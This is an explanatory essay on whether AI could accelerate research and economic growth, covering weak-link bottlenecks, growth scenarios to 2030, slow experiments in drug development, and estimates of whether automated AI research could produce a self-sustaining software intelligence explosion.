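About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would speed up by a factor of (3/2)², or 2.25. But much of the money pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI could replace only half of that third, research would speed up by a factor of 1.44.

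Machines that take over people's tasks can achieve far more:

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast |
| A quarter | 4 times |
| Half | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

These figures assume that machines are infinitely good at everything they do. Even then, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold acceleration, which is how Benjamin Jones defines "transformative" AI. If they take over 60 per cent of the tasks, they have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that threshold, while at 80 per cent a tenfold improvement is enough. Beyond the halfway point, making AI useful for more kinds of task is a better way to speed up research than improving it at the tasks it already does.

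The effect will differ between fields. Mathematicians need little except thought, which fits the rapid progress machines made in mathematics in 2026, while drug developers depend on slow experiments. The figures also describe only the initial speed-up. If λ/β is 0.32, even a permanent tenfold rise in research effort eventually leaves technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

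Benjamin Jones describes a second bottleneck when research speeds up in only some industries. Suppose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year everywhere, then jumps to 10 per cent a year in industries that account for half of spending. Overall growth is 5.5 per cent at first. But as these industries' products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them. If σ between industries is 0.5, overall growth falls to 3.2 per cent after 25 years and 1.9 per cent after 50, even though productivity growth has not slowed in either half of the economy.

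Much smaller accelerations would still matter. After 150 years, living standards would be about 15 times today's if productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year, and about 47 times if it grew by 2.6 per cent.

### Could automation outrun the weak links?

Tasks that machines cannot yet do limit growth only until machines take them over, so Davidson and colleagues' result for σ below 1 depends on the speed of automation.

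The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of how fast automation must proceed. Suppose the number of researchers is constant, σ is 0.5, and machines do their own tasks so well that only the human tasks limit research. Halving the share of tasks left to people then lets the same researchers do four times as much. If λ is 1, keeping growth from slowing requires research effort to rise by a factor of 2^β each time technology doubles.

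| β | Effort needed for each doubling of technology | Necessary fall in the share of tasks left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 1.15 times as much | 7 per cent |
| 1 (assumed earlier for AI software) | 2 times | 29 per cent |
| 3.1 (the whole economy) | 8.6 times | 66 per cent |

Growth accelerates if the share falls faster than this and the machines' own research capacity keeps up. In software, for example, if people do 40 per cent of research tasks today, their share would have to fall to about 28 per cent or less after one doubling of efficiency, and to 20 per cent or less after two. A single burst of automation is not enough, because the share has to keep falling with every doubling.

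*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post by Dominic Coey replying to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's work, gives several reasons to expect faster automation than in the past. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one kind of idea, which improves every task, but companies would aim research at the tasks that hold them back, and AI developers would use AI to improve AI itself. Coey also suggests that AI could change λ and β by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

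The point about AI improving itself is the strongest, because an average over all machines hides any especially fast feedback loop. The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is weaker. Companies have always had good reasons to automate expensive tasks, so the historical record already includes some of that effort.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow through investment. But Jones and Tonetti's model counts any machine that does a task as capital, so adding digital workers amounts to assuming faster automation. His suggestion to include people working *with* AI, as they often do, would change the model more. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task. If AI made people faster at the tasks that only they can finish, these weak links would improve even before machines could take them over.

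The historical data can't show how fast AI will automate work, because they end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents did much of it. Earlier machines usually needed a new design for each new task, but a general-purpose AI system can often move from one task to another with little extra work. The pace of automation depends most on robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten and comforting confused patients for at least several decades. If robots could match a typical worker by around 2030, most of the bottlenecks caused by the need for human workers would disappear soon afterwards, and the main limits might be energy and materials. That forecast assumes that rapid progress on computer-based tasks will extend to physical work, for which there is much less evidence.

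### Growth over the next few years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

They advise thinking first about how rich a country will be, and only then about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in the same time grows by 16.6 per cent a year.

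Moll and Imas also accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but argue that such growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no hugely destructive cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research. The second condition rests on a weak-link argument about consumers. If people save money on what machines produce and spend it on things that machines can't provide, such as human company or scarce land, the automated industries become a smaller part of the economy.

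They have bet that growth in American income per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, because growth of 12 per cent would contradict the argument but still be below the bet's limit.

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published. They do not attach probabilities to the paths. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year.

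| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results* | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
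| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two assumptions gives the share of workers' tasks that AI does or helps with, which is 4 per cent in the modest scenario and 30 per cent in the extreme one, 7.5 times as many. The gain per task, measured in logarithms as in the model, is 2.7 times as large. These two differences make the effect on TFP about 20 times as large, which explains nearly all of the gap in that row. None of the gap comes from weak links, because σ is 0.5 in every scenario.

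Output rises by more than TFP because replacing workers with AI requires more capital, such as chips and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than without AI. If investors responded less to higher returns, with an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, output would be 21 per cent higher instead of 32 per cent.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Their extreme scenario raises the 1.4 per cent to 30 per cent in three and a half years. Machines would then take over about 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly five times the rate that Jones and Tonetti used for 1950 to 2023. This difference is the main reason that work by the same economist can include growth of both 2.5 per cent in 2075 and 15.4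 per cent in 2030.

A single year of 15.4 per cent growth would not be explosive growth. Most of the increase in AI use in this scenario comes after 2027, so a large one-off gain arrives within a few years. Growth would fall back unless machines then took over more tasks, including the physical tasks these scenarios leave out.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected AI to do, and put their answers into the model. The median result was 5.3 per cent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario and slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 per cent expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks suited to it.

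Automated invention contributes almost nothing to any of these figures. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, because research depends partly on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. Their model has no loop in which AI research improves AI, so any gains from such a loop must be included in the assumed productivity gain per task.

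## Could slow experiments and long building times still set the pace?

Even machines that could do every research task would have to wait for some tasks to finish. Cells take time to divide, a patient may need months of treatment before anyone can tell whether a drug works, and a chip factory takes years to build. The models that reach a singularity mostly leave out these delays. In their equations, each improvement speeds up research as soon as it is made.

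### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord starts with a general way to tell whether a growth equation leads to a singularity. Let f(A) be the amount by which capability rises per year when it is at level A. If it is rising by 5 units a year, the next unit takes a fifth of a year. In general, a small step dA takes dA/f(A), and adding up the steps gives the total time to get from A₀ to any higher level A₁:

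t = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A₀ to A₁

If this total stays below some fixed number of years however high A₁ is, capability becomes infinite by then.

Most of the models described so far make f(A) a power of A. With a power, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula, and his counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in each case, and A starts at 2.

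| | Growth proportional to A | Growth proportional to A log A | Growth proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| Third doubling | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 12 months | 7 weeks | 17 hours |
| All doublings together | Never finish | Never finish | 2 years |

An observer who had seen only the first three doublings could hardly tell the last two columns apart.

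A log A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord admits that few equations fall in this range, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. His more important argument is that feedback comes in rounds.

### How long each round takes

An AI system can't speed up the design of later systems until it is finished. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of this feedback loop takes.

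Suppose each round doubles capability. If every round takes six months, capability grows exponentially, reaching 4 times its starting level after one year, about 1,000 times after five, and about a million times after ten. If instead the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. The tenth round ends about nine hours before the end of the year, and the twentieth ends about 30 seconds before.

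Larger gains per round of improvement can't produce a singularity unless the rounds also get shorter. Suppose every round takes six months, but the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16, and so on. Growth is then far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of rounds have finished and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, while the total for rounds of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

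Solomonoff's model from 1985 meets both conditions. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if each round also needs a fixed six months to manufacture the new chips, no doubling can take less than six months. Computers are then only 4 times as fast after four years, and about 4,000 times as fast after ten.

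Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, but they cover so little of AI development that their improvements would soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while machines take over the work and shorten the loops, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as capability approaches a ceiling.

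This is a good argument against taking the date of a singularity literally, but not against very fast growth. If machines made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up stopped there, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Building times matter most for the feedback loop that runs through hardware. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, hardware research contributes about two-thirds of the total feedback when machines do the same share of work everywhere. It also has some of the longest rounds. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. In the model, a singularity comes six years after machines take over software research, which leaves time for only one or two rounds of that length. Existing factories can make new designs sooner, so long building times would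 slow the loop but not stop it.

### Cheap sequencing, expensive drugs

Drug development shows what can happen when some steps of research become almost free and others do not. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In a 2012 paper, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number halved about every nine years. They named the trend "Eroom's Law", which is Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

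Over the same decades, the tools improved greatly. According to an article on the website of Molecule, a research-funding company, DNA sequencing became ten billion times cheaper, and X-ray crystallography, a way of finding the shapes of molecules, became ten thousand times cheaper.

Scannell argues that when the patent on a good drug expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better to earn money. This pushes companies towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Scannell adds that for many of these diseases, tests on cells and animals poorly predict what will work in people. Faster chemistry and sequencing give companies more candidates but don't help them choose the right ones.

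The hundredfold fall is strong evidence that huge improvements in some research tools can leave the whole process no more productive. It is weaker evidence about time, because it measures cost. The number of approvals per year stayed between about 20 and 30 until 2010 and has roughly doubled since. Costs have also risen partly because new drugs have to compete with the many good, cheap ones already available.

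AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program whose creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made another step much faster. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding that shape in the laboratory could take months or years. But researchers designing a cancer drug need to know more than the protein's shape. In the process Benjamin Jones describes, they also have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer and learn how cells modify the protein after making it. Then they have to find a compound that is potent and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

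Testing in people takes the longest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug's three phases of trials take 10.8 years on average, and that fewer than 5 per cent of drugs get through all three.

### Drugs designed with AI

AI has shortened the search for a promising molecule. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the target. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from finding the target to choosing the molecule took about 18 months.

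The rest has been much slower. Insilico had its molecule by early 2021, but it was September 2026 before Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase III trial, the large final stage. Safety trials and a 12-week trial in 71 patients came in between. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. For the placebo group alone, AJMC gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76.

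Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, says the company now takes 13 months on average to choose a molecule, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. If a cancer drug then spends 10.8 years in trials, the faster start shortens the whole process by 11 to 20 per cent. Choosing the molecule instantly would shorten it by at most 27 per cent.

AI could still make drug development more productive if more of the drugs it designs succeeded. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a study by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs with phase I results succeeded, well above the historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a reason for the difference. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while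 phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet better at understanding disease.

The explanation is plausible, but ten drugs are too few to establish it. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true phase II success rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The phase I result may also overstate AI's contribution, since many of these drugs act on targets that researchers already understood well.

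As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Several candidates have failed. One from Verge Genomics, for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Another, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, showed limited benefit (*AI in Drug Discovery*).

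### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of 2024, asks what would limit progress if millions of AI systems were each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
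- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a far more intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the rights of patients restrict what anyone can do.
- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

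Amodei thinks that only the physical laws are absolute, and that intelligence could get around many of the other limits over time, for example by designing a better accelerator or replacing an animal experiment with one on cells.

He estimates that such systems would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment take a certain number of attempts to get right, and each attempt takes time.

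Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years looks less extravagant when measured in rounds of drug development. If a drug takes ten years to go from an idea to a result in patients, 50 to 100 years contain only five to ten rounds in which each generation of drugs builds on the last. Amodei believes a very effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year, so five to ten years would contain the same number of rounds. His forecast therefore requires trials to become about ten times as fast, but it doesn't require machines to learn more from each round than people do.

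His main evidence is that a small number of discoveries, often of new tools, drive most progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them. He also thinks many of these discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists first saw the DNA sequences behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool. This example supports him only in part, because some of the delay was a failure to make connections, which more intelligence would help with, but some was due to missing data. Biologists did not show until 2007 that bacteria use these sequences to fight viruses, and they needed further experiments to find all the parts of the mechanism.

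### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Machines that think better might need fewer experiments. AlphaFold is the clearest case, because its predictions often save researchers from measuring a protein's shape. Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, is another possible example. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, though people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that the pill did better than an approved rival. American regulators should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

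Simulations work best where scientists already have good data or exact laws. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies heavily on simulations to check its warheads, but it has the results of more than a thousand earlier explosions. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside a patient with Alzheimer's, so drug developers lack good simulations for the problems where they need them most.

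A second way to save time is to choose better tests. Scannell argues that a laboratory test's accuracy in predicting results in patients usually matters more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many candidates. For example, suppose the true effects of candidate drugs follow a bell curve, and a company develops whichever candidate scores highest. Testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 improves the winner's expected effect by about half, while doubling the correlation between test scores and true effects doubles it.

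Scannell attributes much of the modest recovery in drug approvals since 2010 to genetics, which helped researchers build accurate tests for some rare diseases with simple causes. He still expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because it would learn from the same unreliable data. Amodei answers this kind of objection by saying he means machines that design and direct new experiments, not just programs that analyse old results. If such machines could invent tests for Alzheimer's as good as the existing ones for bacterial infections, they would remove much of the problem Scannell describes. But researchers would still need results from patients to find out whether a new test was accurate.

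Better drugs would also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Amodei says trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, and contrasts these with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial began in July 2020 and produced its final efficacy result in November, after 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 of them on placebo. The trial was fast partly because the vaccine worked well and partly because the virus was spreading quickly. A treatment meant to slow ageing would need decades of observation, however well it worked, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome.

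Machines could also run many experiments at once. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them in parallel. Even experiments that normally follow one another can overlap if a laboratory runs extra ones. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each takes three months, and each has two possible results that determine what to try next. One at a time, they take 30 months. If the laboratory runs the first experiment together with both possible versions of the second, and does the same for each later pair, it finishes in 15 months and runs 15 experiments instead of ten. To finish in three months, it would have to start all 1,023 possible experiments at once. A machine that could predict most of the results correctly would need far fewer, because it could skip the experiments that were unlikely to matter.

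## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

If a self-sustaining acceleration happens anywhere, it will probably start in AI research, because a better AI model can start work on its successor immediately, in as many copies as the company's chips can run. A better drug doesn't help a drug company do more research in this way. Drug developers also have to wait to see how patients respond, while AI developers wait mainly for computers.

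Chan and colleagues add that AI research is almost entirely digital, that many of its results are easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

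A workforce of that size would give AI research a large one-time boost. Whether progress then keeps accelerating with the same chips and people depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

### Three links in the loop

If a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, its *algorithmic efficiency* has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues follow such a gain around the feedback loop and find that acceleration sustains itself if

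returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first and third terms are easier to estimate than the second:

1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computing power used for training has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.
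2. They take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, which makes the returns to research 1. Doubling research effort then doubles efficiency.
3. To close the loop, 4.5 extra points of capability have to double research effort. That is 15 per cent a point, in the logarithmic units of the model.

They then roughly estimate how much each point has contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

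The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is self-reported and labour is only one part of research effort. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the average over those nine would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they don't rule out that it soon will be.

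Even a loop that passes the threshold might produce only a growth spurt if training a model has weak links that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements cost little, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

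### More workers and more skills

In the three-term condition, capability is a single number. Tadepalli splits the feedback into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

For the feedback to sustain itself, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. Capability gains alone don't enlarge the machine workforce, so the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

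Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the return for capability takes more steps:

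1. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Judging by how long METR's tasks are, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
3. About 46 per cent of the growth in task length came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. With computing power fixed, AI would therefore take over about 69 per cent of the remaining human work each year.
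4. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between tasks, this raises the maximum speed of research about 20-fold a year. Comparing that with the 2.4-fold growth in staff gives a return of 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence.

| | Best estimate | 95 per cent range | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
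|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both at once | | | 49 per cent |

Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat the 49 per cent as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The 60 per cent in step 2 depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. But replacing the 60 per cent with the lowest value Tadepalli considers would still give a return for capability of about 1.4, if the other inputs stayed the same. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

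### How fast is efficiency rising?

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

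Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects estimates for training. The table also includes estimates from Tadepalli and from Cunningham and colleagues. Its last column shows the returns to research, assuming research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Published range | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 1.0 |
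| Training, using the Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 times | 2–50 | 1.6 |
| Training, from a separate comparison of models | 20 times | 2–200 | 2.7 |
| Ho's own best guess for all training | 10 times | 2–50 | 2.1 |
| Training a model to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | – | 0.9 |
| Retraining old designs, extrapolated to large models | 2.2 times | – | 0.7 |
| The part of those gains that doesn't depend on model scale | 1.09 times | – | 0.1 |
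| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 | 1.1 |

These differences are large enough to reverse the result from the three-term condition. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops from 15 per cent a point to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

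The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so researchers have few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold. Ho regards such results as obvious outliers, but a method that can produce them is not very reliable when there are only a handful of models to compare.

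A deeper problem is that some of the measured progress may have come from growing computing power. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a run 100 million times larger than the first gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from newer designs and training methods. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

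A single innovation can look like continuing progress, because larger training runs benefit more from it. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop growing too, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration is supposed to need no extra chips.

The 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found innovations of this kind because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at the scale those chips allow. Ho considers better data another major source of progress, and one that may depend less on scale. On balance, Ho now thinks a software-driven explosion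 is less likely, but still possible.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if the returns to research were comfortably above 1, machines did all AI research, and neither computing power nor data limited them. They take their parameters from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimates of the returns are about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models.

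Averaged over three fields of AI, the duplication parameter (λ) is 1.40 and the difficulty parameter (β) is 1.01. Machine research effort rises in proportion to software quality, A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), as in the earlier model with a fixed number of chips. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The exponent, λ − β, is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long.
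3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, which is about 8.5. Software is then roughly 360 times as good as at the start.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all this takes about 17 months. A year of progress at the old pace then takes five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas 2.6-fold, when duplicated work should make the increase less than twofold. With λ set to 1 and the same returns, the tenfold rise takes 12 doublings and 23 months, a smaller difference than one might expect.

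The uncertainty about the returns, which must be above 1 for acceleration, matters much more. The 90 per cent range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

The example also leaves out the time needed to train each new generation of models. Its eighth doubling takes about three weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers would have to find most of the later gains without training a new model from scratch, for instance by repeatedly improving an existing one.

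Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could still become between one million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. If this is roughly right, a ceiling on efficiency would be less of a problem, because the 360-fold gain in the example would use up only a small part of that range. But nobody has measured how much room for improvement is left.

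### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. Millions of machine researchers with good ideas might therefore spend most of their time waiting for the computing power to test them.

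Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and the work of researchers. If the number of chips is fixed and machines can do everything human researchers do, the condition for an explosion is:

| How well researchers can replace computing power | Condition for an explosion |
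|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | λ/β is above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | λ/β times researchers' share of research spending is above 1 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get *easier* to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, human researchers could have produced an explosion without any help from machines.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew quickly, so an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count these large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this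 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

Both estimates come from only 27 observations. The first falls to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. The second stays close to zero or below it in all their checks, but they lacked data on how much computing power the companies used for research and assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data can't show what companies do when the number changes.

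Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so adding researchers alone has a third of the effect of adding both. This lowers all their estimates of the returns to well below 1, with the estimate for language models falling from 1.9 to 0.6. Even the fastest efficiency growth in the table above, 20-fold a year, would leave the returns at 0.9. If σ is 1, better measurements of efficiency probably wouldn't show that software alone could produce an explosion.

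A bottleneck could still allow a large temporary acceleration. Davidson's 2025 post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. In the comments, Davidson accepts a reader's argument that σ is probably higher, because the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson adds that this argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments.

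Researchers also disagree about whether better software could relieve the shortage. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers could keep speeding them up on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model includes an effect that cancels this gain. Better algorithms let small experiments run on less computing power, but they also let a company train a more advanced model, which requires larger experiments, so the number of experiments it can run near the frontier stays the same.

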